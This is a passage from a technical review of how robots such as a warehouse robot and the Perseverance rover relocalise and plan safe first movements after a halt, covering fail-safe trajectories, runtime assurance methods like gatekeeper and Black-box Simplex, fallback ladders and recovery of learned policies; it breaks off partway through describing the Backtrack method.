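### Sensing more widely after a halt

A halted robot can turn in place to bring a new part of the room into view. In *Tackling the Kidnapped Robot Problem via Sparse Feasible Hypothesis Sampling*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a laser scanner that covered 220°, so the robot could not see the other 140° without turning. Turning needs space. If the warehouse robot is 1.2 m long as well as 0.8 m wide, its corners sweep out a circle 1.44 m across, which fits in the 2.4 m aisle only if nobody is standing next to the robot.

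Cameras on a movable mast can take a full panorama while the wheels stay still. In dim light, a stationary camera can use a longer exposure without blurring the racks, although a person who walks through the picture may blur or vanish. The robot can also switch on sensors and lights that it does not need for driving. *ShadowNav* proposes that a lunar rover use a lamp and a pair of cameras to find crater rims in the dark and match them with craters on an orbital map.

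Tests of Censible, the program that locates the Perseverance rover, suggest which kinds of extra data help. Nash and colleagues ran it on 264 sets of pictures from Mars and counted every error above 5 m as a gross failure. The program failed 6 times when it had only one pair of stereo images, and never when it had two or more. It failed 3 times when it used only terrain within 10 m of the rover, and never when it used terrain out to 20 m. Image resolution mattered much less. Reducing the images from 1280 × 960 to 320 × 240 pixels did no harm, and failures became common only at 80 × 60, where there were 46. A robot that has time to collect more images should therefore look in more directions before it takes sharper pictures.

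The robot can also search more of the map, but a larger area contains more places that can match by chance. When the group widened Censible's search from 30 m to 100 m around the estimated position, the system still made no gross errors, but it made one at 150 m.

Zhang and colleagues call relocalisation active when the robot moves to gather evidence and passive when it stays still. Moving lets the robot tell apart places that look the same from one spot, but it has to drive without a reliable pose estimate. Staying still is safer and usually quicker, as long as the view from where it stopped is distinctive.

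### How well current methods find a lost robot

Zhang and colleagues built a passive method that needs one laser scan and a floor map. The program first spreads candidate positions over the map, about one per square metre, and keeps only those the robot could have reached. For each candidate, it calculates the scan the robot would record there, then ranks the candidates by how closely their calculated scans match the real one. It then takes them in batches of 200, tries 32 headings at each position, and refines the best poses with a more careful score between 0 and 1. It stops when a pose scores above 0.95.

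The group compared this with three other programs. GMCL is a particle filter. Cartographer, a widely used mapping program, searches the map by ruling out whole regions at a time. CBGL scores a dense set of random poses. The tests used eight marked positions in each of two buildings, with 20 trials per position. A trial succeeded if the program placed the robot within 0.5 m and 30° of its true pose in under 30 s.

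Bilevich, Buber and Halperin (2026), in *Lifelong Localization in Dynamic Indoor Environments Combining Odometry with Sparse Distance Sampling*, use only sixteen distance readings. Their program treats all possible poses as a three-dimensional box, with two dimensions for position and one for heading. It splits the box into eight smaller ones, discards any in which too few of the readings could match the map, and repeats this with the rest until the boxes are tiny. The program then uses odometry to find which of the surviving poses stay consistent as the robot moves. It starts a new search with every set of readings, so it does not need to detect a kidnapping.

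Researchers picked up a real robot and put it down at ten places in each of three environments, with people nearby and some of the furniture moved. For comparison, they ran nav2-amcl, a standard particle filter, and set it to search the whole map as soon as the robot was put down.

| Method | Test sites | Success at each site | Time at each site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single scan, ranked candidates | Offices and laboratories; long corridors | 83%; 86% | 1.0 s; 0.5 s |
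| Cartographer | Same | 56%; 60% | 11–29 s; 10–19 s |
| CBGL | Same | 45%; 31% | about 3 s; 2 s |
| GMCL | Same | 16%; 6% | 17–29 s; 22–25 s |
| Sixteen readings, shrinking boxes | Laboratory; apartment; office floor | 10, 10 and 10 of 10 | under 1 s; 12.3 s; 15.7 s |
| nav2-amcl | Same | 7, 2 and 0 of 10 | 59 s; 57 s; none |

The upper four rows are not comparable with the lower two. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues the robot stood still, which puts a particle filter at a disadvantage because it relies mainly on movement to tell its guesses apart. Bilevich and colleagues let the robot creep forward until the program settled on one pose, which a robot in safe mode may not be free to do. They also counted a trial once the program had settled, which does not guarantee that the pose was right. Even after thirty successes in a row, the true failure rate could be almost 10%, at 95% confidence.

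The single-scan method did much worse at two positions than on average. It succeeded in only 10% of trials at one position in the offices and 5% at one in the corridors, but in at least 80% at every other position. A robot that halts at one of the bad positions will gain little from trying again, because the next scan will look the same, so it needs another sensor or a different viewpoint.

### Perseverance locates itself on Mars

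Mars has no satellite navigation, and for five years Perseverance depended on people to correct the drift in its position estimate. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026), the estimate could be off by up to 35 m after a long drive. After each drive, the rover sent a 360-degree panorama to Earth, where mapping experts matched it with pictures from orbit. They sent back the rover's position, confirmation that it was safe to continue, and the next set of driving instructions. The process could take a day or more.

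Mars Global Localization, which has Censible at its core, lets the rover match its images to the orbital map itself. The rover first finds its heading from the sun's position, so the program only has to search for the rover's location. The navigation cameras then take five stereo pairs covering 360 degrees. The program calculates the distance to each point in the images and redraws the scene as if from above, in 25 cm squares, the same resolution as the orbital map.

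The overhead picture and the map may still look very different because the sun was in a different position when each was taken. *LunarLoc* (2025) describes an earlier version of this approach, used on the rovers Spirit and Opportunity, as highly sensitive to lighting. Censible therefore ignores absolute brightness. For each square, it records only whether each of the eight neighbouring squares is brighter or darker, then counts how many of these comparisons differ between the picture and the map. It adds a smaller penalty for differences in ground height. The program tries the picture at 240 × 240 positions, covering 30 m in every direction, and chooses the one with the lowest total.

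The 264 test panoramas came from all the rover's suitable stops over two and a half years. The average error was 0.36 m and the largest was 1.07 m, measured against positions worked out by human experts. Those positions are accurate only to about half a metre, so some of the measured error may be the experts'. JPL gives the accuracy as about 25 cm, which is the most common error rather than the average. Two older image-comparison methods were wrong by more than 5 m in 225 and 216 of the 264 cases. The new method had no gross failures, so its true failure rate on similar terrain is probably below 1.1%.

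The rover's main computers are too slow for this work because their radiation-resistant hardware dates from 1997. The program runs on a smartphone processor that Perseverance carried to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. This processor is more than 100 times faster but has no protection against radiation, which can change bits in its memory. The team therefore runs the program at least twice, and one of the main computers compares the results.

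*A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions* (Nash, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a January 2025 trial of this check in which two runs gave positions 1 mm apart. The rover rejected both because the rule then required identical results. Memory tests that summer found up to 27 unreliable bits, and the team wrote a program to keep the affected parts of the memory out of use. New bad bits kept appearing, so they also relaxed the rule, which now accepts two runs if their positions and uncertainties differ by no more than 10 cm.

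The system first worked in regular operations on 2 February 2026, after the rover had driven 159 m on its own. The first run failed because one image had changed during transfer or storage, which the software detected by comparing checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents. The next two runs gave identical answers. The rover corrected its estimated position by 1.27 m and reduced its uncertainty from 8.4 m to 1.5 m. On 16 February the system worked again, correcting the estimate by 35 cm. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026), by October the newest software could check the position mid-drive.

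The calculation takes about two minutes, but sending the images to the faster processor over a slow cable takes about 30 minutes. The rover can do other work during the transfer. This is much faster than waiting a day, but it would still be too slow for a robot that is blocking an aisle.

### Places that look alike

The repeated runs on Perseverance protect against faulty memory. They would not catch a false match, in which the program picks a place that resembles the right one. The same program with the same pictures would pick the same wrong place each time. To catch false matches, the rover rejects a result if either of two confidence measures is too low, or if the correction is larger than a set limit.

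One confidence measure in Censible is how steeply the score worsens around the best position. A steep drop means that the position is precise, but a second position some distance away may fit almost as well. The program has to compare the best candidate with the next best one elsewhere on the map to detect this.

In a warehouse whose racks repeat every 2.5 m, a scan from the middle of a row fits equally well at every bay. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no method can resolve this from a single scan, because the scan lacks the necessary information. Their tests show that a good score is weak evidence of the right pose in repetitive places. When they let the program stop at a score of 0.91 instead of 0.95, success in the offices fell from 83% to 75%, because it more often accepted a lookalike before reaching the right place. In the corridors, success was slightly lower when the program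 searched every candidate (83%) than when it stopped at 0.95 (86%), so some wrong poses may have scored higher than the right ones.

If no candidate reaches the threshold, their program still returns the one with the highest score. That is reasonable when the robot's operator will look at the result, but in a recovery the software should report that the pose is unknown.

A limit on the size of the correction works well if the earlier estimate was roughly right. If odometry drifts by 2%, the warehouse robot can be about 0.6 m off after 30 m, so a match that moves it by a whole bay is suspicious. But in the running example the estimate had already slipped by one bay, so the limit would reject the correct match, which moves the robot by 2.5 m. After a kidnapping the limit is useless, because the old pose contains no information about the new one.

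The robot therefore needs evidence that does not depend on the old pose or on the shape of the racks, such as a rack label. Suppose two bays fit the scan equally well, and the label reader confuses them once in 100 readings. Reading one label changes the odds from even to 99 to 1. A second label that agrees raises them to 9,801 to 1, but only if errors in the two readings are independent. If the map has the wrong labels for a whole row, both readings will support the same wrong bay.

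The robot can also rule out candidate positions by moving slowly forward. If there should be a gap in the racks at one candidate position but the scanner detects none, that candidate is wrong. Where the racks are identical, the robot may have to travel many metres to find such a difference, so it is usually better to head for the nearest label.

### How accurate the pose must be

The warehouse robot has 0.8 m of clearance on each side. If its sideways error follows a normal distribution, 99.7% of errors lie within three standard deviations. A three-sigma rule requires three standard deviations to fit within the clearance, so the standard deviation must be below 0.8/3, or about 0.27 m. This leaves no room for other errors. If the designer reserves 0.2 m of the clearance for imprecise steering, the limit drops to 0.6/3, or 0.2 m.

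Heading matters as much as position once the robot moves. A heading error of 3° carries it 0.26 m sideways over 5 m, a third of its clearance. In their tests, Zhang and colleagues counted a pose as successful if it was within 0.5 m and 30°. That is far too loose for driving, although the successful poses were usually within about 0.1 m and 3°. Zhang and colleagues meant the criterion for starting a more precise tracking program, which should reduce the error before the robot moves.

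In an aisle, the robot's sideways position is easier to estimate than its position along the aisle, because the scanner measures the distance to both racks directly. The robot can satisfy the three-sigma rule and still be at the wrong bay. The rule also assumes that errors cluster around the true pose. A false match can put the estimate off by 2.5 m or 5 m while the reported standard deviation stays small, so the robot has to rule out false matches separately. Designers must also decide how long the error may exceed the limit before the robot reacts. European vehicle regulation has a separate rule for brief localisation errors.

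### What a correct pose leaves unknown

A correct pose shows where the robot is on a map made earlier, but not who or what has arrived since. The better localisation methods reach the right pose by ignoring new arrivals. Zhang and colleagues give less influence to the laser beams that fit the map worst, and Bilevich and colleagues accept a pose when 20% to 30% of the readings disagree with the map. This keeps the pose correct in a crowd, but many of the mismatched readings come from people, so the robot needs a separate obstacle check that uses those mismatched readings.

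Perseverance has a similar gap because Censible discards all terrain within 3 m of the rover to remove its body and shadow from the picture. JPL's *Mars Global Localization Pinpoints Perseverance’s Location* shows another blank area in the panorama of 2 February, where the back of the rover blocked the cameras. The rover could therefore place itself on the map to within a metre or so, yet learn nothing from this step about a rock beside its wheel.

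On the warehouse robot, a scanner that measures in one horizontal plane can miss a person lying below that plane or a forklift's raised forks above it. Outward-facing sensors cannot detect what is under the machine. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi moved off after a collision without detecting the pedestrian beneath it. Staying stopped for longer does not help, because the sensors still do not cover these areas.

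The robot can use what it observed before the halt. If a person came within a metre of it and no sensor has detected that person leaving, the software should treat the nearby blind spots as occupied. Any other space that the sensors have not covered since the halt should count as unknown, even if the map shows it as free. A sensor or a person must check that space before the robot moves towards it.

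## Planning the first cautious movement

Once the warehouse robot has a pose and has checked the space around it with its sensors, it can plan a movement. The first movement after a halt is short and slow, and ends with the robot standing still. The robot might creep half a metre towards the next rack label at 0.3 m/s, then stop. The stopping-distance formula gives only 0.11 m at that speed.

The plan is short because predictions of where people will be soon become too broad to use. Someone who walks at up to 2 m/s can be anywhere within 2 m of their last known position after one second, and within 6 m after three. A planner that must avoid every place the person could reach soon has no free space left in an aisle 2.4 m wide. Low speed helps because halving the robot's speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter.

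The plan ends with the robot stopped, so its safety doesn't depend on the planner finding another plan in time. The planner might fail to find one because somebody had stepped into the aisle or because the computer was busy. The robot therefore adopts a new plan only if that plan also ends in a safe stop.

The first movement rarely has to end at an exact spot, which makes planning easier. When Zheng and colleagues relaxed the permitted position error from 5 cm to 15 cm, their planner GeoDiff certified 102 of the 139 tasks instead of 61.

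### Why the robot always has a safe plan

Suppose the robot replans at regular intervals, and every plan is a movement followed by a stop. A plan passes the check if the robot never enters space that an obstacle could occupy at that moment, including while it brakes, and if the plan ends in a state where the robot can safely remain.

It can be proved by induction that the robot then has a checked plan in every planning cycle. At the start, the robot is standing still in a safe place, and the plan "stay here" passes the check. Suppose the robot is executing a checked plan in some cycle. While it moves, the planner prepares a new plan that begins where the robot will be at the start of the next cycle. If the new plan passes in time, the robot switches to it. If the new plan fails or comes too late, the robot continues with the rest of the old plan, including its stop, which the earlier check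 covered. Either way, it has a checked plan in the next cycle, and the same reasoning applies to every later cycle.

Pek and Althoff use this argument for cars in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) applies it where obstructions or sensor limits hide part of the surroundings.

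The proof needs five assumptions:

1. The robot starts in a place where standing still is safe.
2. Its tracking errors, delays and braking stay within known limits.
3. The predicted regions contain everything that people and vehicles will actually do.
4. The check is correct, and the robot treats a late result as a failure.
5. A safe stopping place stays safe.

The third assumption is the hardest to satisfy. The rest of an old plan is still safe a second later only because the original check allowed for every possible movement during that second. New observations can only rule out some of those movements. If the software treated a gap between racks as empty and a person steps out of it, the old plan was never safe. The planner must therefore assume that someone could step out of any space the sensors have not covered.

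The fifth assumption can fail if the robot waits for a long time. A stopped robot may be safe in an aisle until a forklift needs to pass. To join certified plans into a longer sequence, Zheng and colleagues require that every state in which one plan might stop is an allowed starting state for the next, and that the information about the surroundings is still valid. They do not assume that a next plan exists or that a stopped robot stays safe as its surroundings change.

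The proof also says nothing about progress. A robot that never finds a second plan satisfies it by standing in the aisle all day.

### How fast the robot may creep

Let D be the distance ahead that the sensors have confirmed as free, and m a margin for error in the pose. The robot must be able to stop within what remains:

v·t + v²/(2b) ≤ D − m.

Here t is again the reaction delay and b the braking deceleration. Multiplying by 2b and completing the square gives the same speed limit as for the oily floor, with D − m as the available distance:

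v = −b·t + √(b²t² + 2b(D − m)).

If the warehouse robot has 1.2 m of free space and a margin of 0.15 m, it must stop within 1.05 m. With a delay of 0.3 s and braking at 2 m/s², its speed limit is −0.6 + √4.56, or about 1.5 m/s. The limit is lower when the pose is less certain. For example, if the standard deviation of the pose along the aisle is 0.2 m and the designer uses three standard deviations as the margin, the robot must stop within 0.6 m and the limit falls to about 1.1 m/s. Gentler braking also lowers the limit, to about 1.2 m/s with the original margin if the robot brakes at only 1 m/s² to protect a tall load.

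The robot cannot reach 1.5 m/s in this space because it starts from rest and needs part of the distance to accelerate. If it accelerates at 1 m/s², it reaches 1.0 m/s after 0.5 m. It then covers 0.3 m during the delay and 0.25 m while braking, for a total of the full 1.05 m. It can go faster only if its sensors confirm more free space as it advances.

The calculation so far assumes that nothing else moves. Suppose that a person could appear at the far end of the free space and walk towards the robot at speed u. The robot takes t + v/b seconds to stop, and the person covers u·(t + v/b) in that time. The condition becomes

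v·t + v²/(2b) + u·(t + v/b) ≤ D − m.

| Person's speed (m/s) | Robot's speed limit (m/s) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.76 |
| 1.6 | 0.47 |
| 2.0 | 0.33 |
| 3.5 | 0 |

A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the walking speed in ISO 13855, reduces the robot's speed limit by more than two thirds. Someone running at 3.5 m/s would cover the whole 1.05 m before the brakes acted, so the robot could not move safely at any speed. To drive at 1.5 m/s with a person walking towards it, the robot would need about 2.8 m of free space instead of 1.2 m.

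Keeping to the permitted speed guarantees only that the robot will have stopped before any contact with the person, who may still bump into it. *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019) sets a similar goal, called not-at-fault behaviour. It divides the task into predicting the surroundings correctly and responding correctly to those predictions, and offers a guarantee only for the response.

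### Fail-safe trajectories for cars

The speed limit works for a robot moving straight ahead in an aisle. A car in traffic can also swerve, and the vehicles around it may be moving in the same direction. Pek and Althoff account for both by checking each planned movement separately.

The program takes an intended movement from any planner, a map, and the positions and speeds of nearby road users. It works out everywhere these road users could legally reach. In the tests, it allowed for pedestrian speeds of up to 2 m/s. It then finds the last moment on the intended path when the car could still avoid a collision. From that moment it plans a fail-safe trajectory, an emergency manoeuvre that ends in a state where the car can remain safe, such as standing still on the shoulder.

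The program first tries braking alone. If braking is not enough, it tries swerving into the next lane. It then joins the safe first part of the intended movement to the emergency manoeuvre, and the car may execute only this combination. If the program finds no valid emergency manoeuvre, the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre from the previous cycle.

Pek and Althoff made 127 test drives in a BMW 7 Series. In one, they used a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and made the car weave from side to side. The car accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy vehicle, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped it just in front. In another test, the car swerved around a foam pedestrian with a sideways acceleration of 4.8 m/s², the highest of any test. The pedestrian dummy stood still while the software simulated its movement into the lane. The check took between 13 and 26 ms in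 the three scenarios with reported times. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) reports a similar result on recorded traffic, where the car executed only safe trajectories although its planner did not account for other road users.

To find out how often the method would intervene, the pair recorded four commuter drives near Munich with a person at the wheel, then ran the check on the recordings. On the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed (1.6%). In 47 of these the situation was unsafe, usually because the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead. The other 54 were false alarms, 33 of them caused by missing right-of-way rules and 14 by the optimisation software failing to find an existing solution. The longest false alarm lasted 1.75 s and would have slowed the car by about 30%. The check never controlled the car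 on these drives, so nobody knows how the surrounding traffic would have reacted.

The guarantee depends on the sensors detecting every road user who comes into view, and on those road users mostly obeying the law. Pek and Althoff argue that if a collision occurs, they can show somebody else broke a traffic rule. This argument is weaker in a warehouse, where a person may walk backwards out of an aisle without breaking any rule.

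Designers also have to choose how hard to brake in the emergency manoeuvre. Gentle braking is more comfortable but takes longer, so the planner has to predict further ahead and rejects more movements. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range* uses 4 m/s² as a compromise. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) builds a driving system from many separate behaviours and requires each one to supply a fail-safe trajectory with its normal plan, so the system always has a fallback.

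### Choosing the latest safe moment to switch

Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022), in *gatekeeper*, describe a check for robots that discover obstacles as they move. Its inputs are the learned controller's intended path, a safe controller, a model of the robot and a set of states in which the safe controller can keep the robot indefinitely. The algorithm simulates the robot following the learned controller for a time T and the safe controller after that. A candidate is valid if the robot stays out of harm throughout and finishes in the set. The output is the longest valid T:

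T* = max{T : the candidate that switches at time T is valid}.

If T* is greater than zero, the learned controller continues. The robot stores T* and counts it down, so the learned controller cannot run past the switch unless a later search finds a new valid candidate. If there is no valid candidate at the start, the robot stays with the safe controller.

An older method, model predictive shielding, tests only one value of T, the interval until the next update. The difference matters when the robot has to cross a place where it must not stop. Suppose the warehouse robot, 1.2 m long, is crossing a forklift lane 3 m wide at 0.5 m/s, and its safe controller can only brake. Shielding keeps the robot at the edge, because a stop one step later would leave it in the lane. gatekeeper also tests larger values of T, including one that lets the robot stop safely on the far side. The crossing takes 8.4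 s, so if forklifts drive at 3 m/s, the robot must first confirm that about 25 m of the lane is clear in each direction.

Halfway across the lane, however, the robot has no safe place to stop. If its prediction about forklifts is wrong, or a wheel jams, it is stuck there. The robot has just lost and regained its pose when it first moves after a halt, so it is safer to require that it can stop safely at any point along the way.

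Agrawal and colleagues demonstrated gatekeeper in a simulated firefighting mission and on a real four-rotor drone that sensed its obstacles in flight. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares gatekeeper with shielding and with the backup control barrier function, which continuously adjusts the learned controller's commands. In one simulation, a robot had to travel down a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly came through at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed, but the robot could hide in a side pocket.

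| Method | Share of time under the normal controller | Reached the goal | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.9 ms |
| gatekeeper, candidates tested in parallel | 87.5% | Yes | 1.3 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.3 ms |
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | No | 10.3 ms |

With the other two methods, the robot kept returning to the pocket. The figures average only five runs, and the normal controller was conventional. The obstacle also moved predictably, which suited a check that looked up to 22 s ahead. With people nearby, the regions they could reach would fill the corridor long before then, and gatekeeper would have little advantage over shielding. Kim and colleagues also note that gatekeeper behaves almost like shielding if the search covers too short a time or too few values of T, and that all three methods depend on an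 accurate model and a good safe controller.

Later work extends the method. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) derives bounds on how far the resulting path can fall short of the best one. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025) applies the method to groups of aircraft and includes a demonstration with small drones. A computer calculated the flight paths beforehand because replanning quickly and sharing information on board was too difficult, so the demonstration shows only that drones can follow such paths.

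### Checking plans from unverified controllers

The earlier methods rely on a safe controller or emergency planner that engineers have examined in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops this requirement. It allows errors in both the learned controller and the backup, because the robot executes only command sequences that a trusted decision module has checked.

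At each step, the learned controller proposes one command. The backup controller adds further commands that should bring the system to safety. The decision module simulates the whole sequence or, if the model includes uncertainty, calculates all the states the sequence could lead to. It accepts the sequence only if the system would stay safe both while executing it and while repeating the last command forever afterwards. For the warehouse robot, that last command could be to keep the brakes on. If the sequence fails the check, or the check takes too long, the system continues with the last accepted sequence.

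A bad backup controller reduces the robot's progress but not its safety. But the robot needs one safe sequence of actions at the start, which can be staying where it is if it has halted.

Mehmood and colleagues simulated twelve robots crossing a circle at the same time. The decision module rejected ten proposals, and all the robots reached their targets. The smallest distance between any two robots was 1.724, just above the required 1.7. In a separate test with seven robots, the check took about 1.5 ms when it allowed for sensor errors and 2 ms when it allowed for disturbances to the movement.

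They also simulated F-16 aircraft with collision-avoidance neural networks designed for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other. With the decision module, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet, above the required 1,500. With fifteen aircraft, the smallest distance was also just above the limit. However, their laptop simulated one aircraft only about 55 times faster than real time. If a single processor had to simulate all fifteen, it could look only about 7 s ahead in the 2 s between decisions. On a real aircraft, the check might often finish too late, and the aircraft would then fall back on its stored commands.

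Stored commands also become less reliable with time. The robot executes them without correcting for what has happened since, so a small error in its starting speed grows into a larger error in its position. This is another reason to keep the first plan short.

*Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) also stores commands, but requires the learned controller to supply the recovery commands. The algorithm takes the current state, the learned controller's planned series of commands, and a region in which the safe controller can keep the system safe forever. It simulates the commands one by one. If they lead into the region without breaking a rule, the robot executes the first command and stores the rest as its recovery sequence. Otherwise, it executes the recovery sequence stored earlier and then stays under the safe controller permanently.

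This method can enforce rules about the order of events as well as rules about position. For example, the warehouse robot may have to read a rack label before it lifts a pallet. A small state machine tracks whether the robot has read the label, and the check rejects any sequence in which it lifts the pallet first. The main limitation is that many learned controllers produce only one command at a time. If such a controller cannot propose a complete way back, the check reports a fault even when the next command would have been harmless.

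| Method | Source of the safe ending | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe trajectories | Emergency planner | Execute the previous emergency manoeuvre |
| gatekeeper | Safe controller | Switch at the last time found to be valid |
| Black-box Simplex | Unverified backup controller | Continue the last accepted sequence |
| Stored recovery inputs | Learned controller | Execute the stored sequence, then stay under the safe controller |

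### Choosing where to retreat

These methods require someone to define in advance which places are safe to end in. Standing still is usually safe enough for the warehouse robot, but a delivery drone has to land somewhere. A flat roof may be a good choice, unless there are people on it. Several groups at Stanford and elsewhere have therefore worked on planners that keep a safe place within reach and use foundation models (large models trained on very broad data) to choose it.

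In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) adapted model predictive control (MPC), in which a robot repeatedly plans a short way ahead and executes only the beginning of each plan. Their version accepts a plan only if the robot could still reach safety without its learned perception system, in case that system fails. To detect such failures, they used a monitor and set its alarm threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits how often the monitor misses a failure, provided that the calibration data resemble the conditions in use. They tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway.

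*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, which adds a choice between several retreats. A fast classifier first compares the current scene with familiar ones. If the scene looks unusual, a slower language model determines whether the robot needs to retreat and which retreat to use. Until it finishes, the planner keeps every retreat within reach. The group found that the fast classifier detected anomalies better than GPT models that reasoned in text, even when the classifier used a fairly small language model.

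The robot may have to slow down so that every option is still available when the language model responds. If the response takes 2 s, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 3 m in the meantime and passes a parking bay 2 m ahead before it receives the decision on whether to turn in. To still be able to turn into the bay, the robot must stay below 1 m/s, and lower still if it has to brake before the turn.

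FORTRESS avoids most of this wait by using foundation models to identify possible retreats and likely dangers while the robot is still operating normally (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025, *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*). When the alarm comes, the planner already has a list of destinations and only needs to find a route that avoids the dangerous areas. The group tested parts of the system on data from a four-legged ANYmal robot and flew it on a real drone. In the group's tests, FORTRESS's safety assessments were more accurate than those of slow models that began reasoning only after the alarm. The list can go out of date, though, for example if people have since gathered on the chosen roof.

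A halted warehouse robot needs this speed less than a drone does, because it can stand still while it waits for a language model's answer, although it blocks the aisle while it does. The model's suggestion still has to pass the same check as any other plan, because the route to a sensible destination can be unsafe.

### When no plan passes

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes what a robot should do when the check rejects every movement. The system is for robots driven by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The software generates 8 or 16 possible movements, and a learned model ranks them by expected progress and risk. A fixed set of rules, called the shield, removes any that could cause a collision, exceed the robot's physical limits or leave it unable to brake safely. The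 ranking cannot restore a movement that the shield has removed.

If no movement is left, the robot works through a fallback ladder:

1. It stops, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance.
2. It reverses a short way to the last state in which it had an acceptable movement.
3. It plans again with a shorter horizon and more candidates, and makes the candidates more varied.
4. It asks a person to take over by remote control and saves its sensor data for later study.

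Zhong and colleagues write that the robot tries these steps in order until one succeeds. They also assume that the robot can always stop, so if it followed this rule literally, it would never get past the first step. The sequence makes sense if the robot moves on to the next step whenever it still has no acceptable movement.

Reversing along the aisle can take the warehouse robot back to a point where it can choose another route. But someone may have stepped into the space behind it since it drove through. The robot must check the reverse movement against fresh sensor data, and it should not reverse if it has no rear sensors. Some learned controllers for robot arms also back up to return to familiar situations.

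A shorter horizon makes the third step more likely to succeed. A person walking at 2 m/s could reach any point within 4 m in 2 s, but only within 1 m in 0.5 s. The robot may therefore be able to creep forward for 0.5 s even when it finds no acceptable movement lasting 2 s. Extra candidates help only if there is an acceptable movement that the first set missed.

The group tested the system in simulation on ten long tasks from a robot-manipulation benchmark, with 600 attempts for each version.

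| Version | Tasks completed | Attempts with a collision | Attempts that used the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model alone | 54% | 18% | 0% |
| With the shield | 55% | 4% | 11% |
| With the ranking | 59% | 9% | 0% |
| With both | 62% | 3% | 8% |

The shield accounts for most of the fall in collisions, while the ranking mainly helps the robot finish its task. Adding the shield to the ranking raised task completion by three percentage points, but that gain could be chance. With both in use, collisions still occurred in 3% of attempts. The shield guarantees safety only against hazards in its model, so it can miss a glass door, a heavier load than expected, or a person who steps in after the check.

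On the robot's own computer, the shield took 14 ms, while the complete decision took a median of 590 ms and more than 870 ms in the slowest 1% of cases. A robot driving at 1.5 m/s covers 2 cm in 14 ms but almost 0.9 m in 590 ms. The robot therefore runs the shield in every control cycle and uses the latest ranking when it is ready. An external computer reduced the median to 165 ms, but 0.4% of decisions missed their 300 ms deadline. In those cases, the robot had to continue without a new ranking.

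Zhong and colleagues call for developers to report how often robots reach each step of the ladder, but they give only the overall rate themselves, so it is unclear how often reversing or replanning solved the problem. With the full system, people intervened in 12% of attempts, but only 8% of attempts used the ladder, so at least a third of the interventions happened in attempts that did not use it.

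## Returning a learned policy to situations it can handle

A scene that is unfamiliar to a robot's learned controller, such as the plastic film hanging across the aisle in the earlier example, is still unfamiliar after the robot stops. Researchers usually call such a controller a policy, a rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. Many policies are trained to imitate recorded demonstrations, most of which show a task going well. A robot arm that has knocked over a cup will therefore probably fail again after a restart if its training data contains no cups lying on their sides.

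Robots often create situations their learned policies can't handle. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, counts compounding errors among the main problems of deployed policies. A small mistake gives the robot a slightly unfamiliar view, which makes the next mistake more likely. Extra time helps little. Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, gave three policies twice the usual number of steps for a set of long simulated tasks, and success rose by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points. Recovery has to return the robot to a situation the policy can handle before the policy resumes control.

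### Leftover actions and stale memory

Many policies compute a short sequence of actions at a time. In Landeg and Tambe's tests, a small vision-language-action model called SmolVLA executed ten actions, or half a second of movement at 20 actions per second, before computing new ones. If a monitor stops the arm after the fourth action, six remain. These are often relative movements, such as 1 cm forward. If the recovery has pulled the arm back by 10 cm, the remaining actions will leave the gripper 10 cm short of the object, and it may close without grasping it. The robot should discard the remaining actions and let the policy compute a new sequence from new images.

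Internal memory is harder to handle. Some policies use recurrent networks, which carry a summary of earlier images from step to step. If such a network keeps running while somebody's hand covers the camera, its memory fills with images of the hand. If it pauses during the halt, its memory reflects the scene before the halt. Clearing the memory solves both problems but erases useful information, so a robot that has packed one of two identical parts might start again with the first.

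A compromise is to clear the memory, then run the policy on fresh images for a few seconds without executing its output. The 1995 Simplex design started new modules in a similar way, monitoring their output without using it. The experiments described below do not compare these options, so we can't tell from them how much a memory reset contributes to a successful recovery.

The monitor may need a reset too. Agia describes a monitor that predicts failures from inconsistencies in the policy's behaviour over time. After a recovery, the new action sequence should differ from the old one, so a monitor that still compares the two could raise a false alarm when the policy resumes.

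### Retracing the arm's path

Landeg and Tambe built a recovery program, Backtrack, for frozen vision-language-action models, meaning models that nobody retrains. It works in four steps:

1. A small extra network reads signals that the model has already computed and estimates the probability that the current attempt will fail.
2. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the program pauses the model and moves the arm back along its recent path.
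3. The retreat ends after a fixed number of steps. In an adaptive version, it ends when the estimate falls below a second, lower threshold, within a minimum and maximum length.
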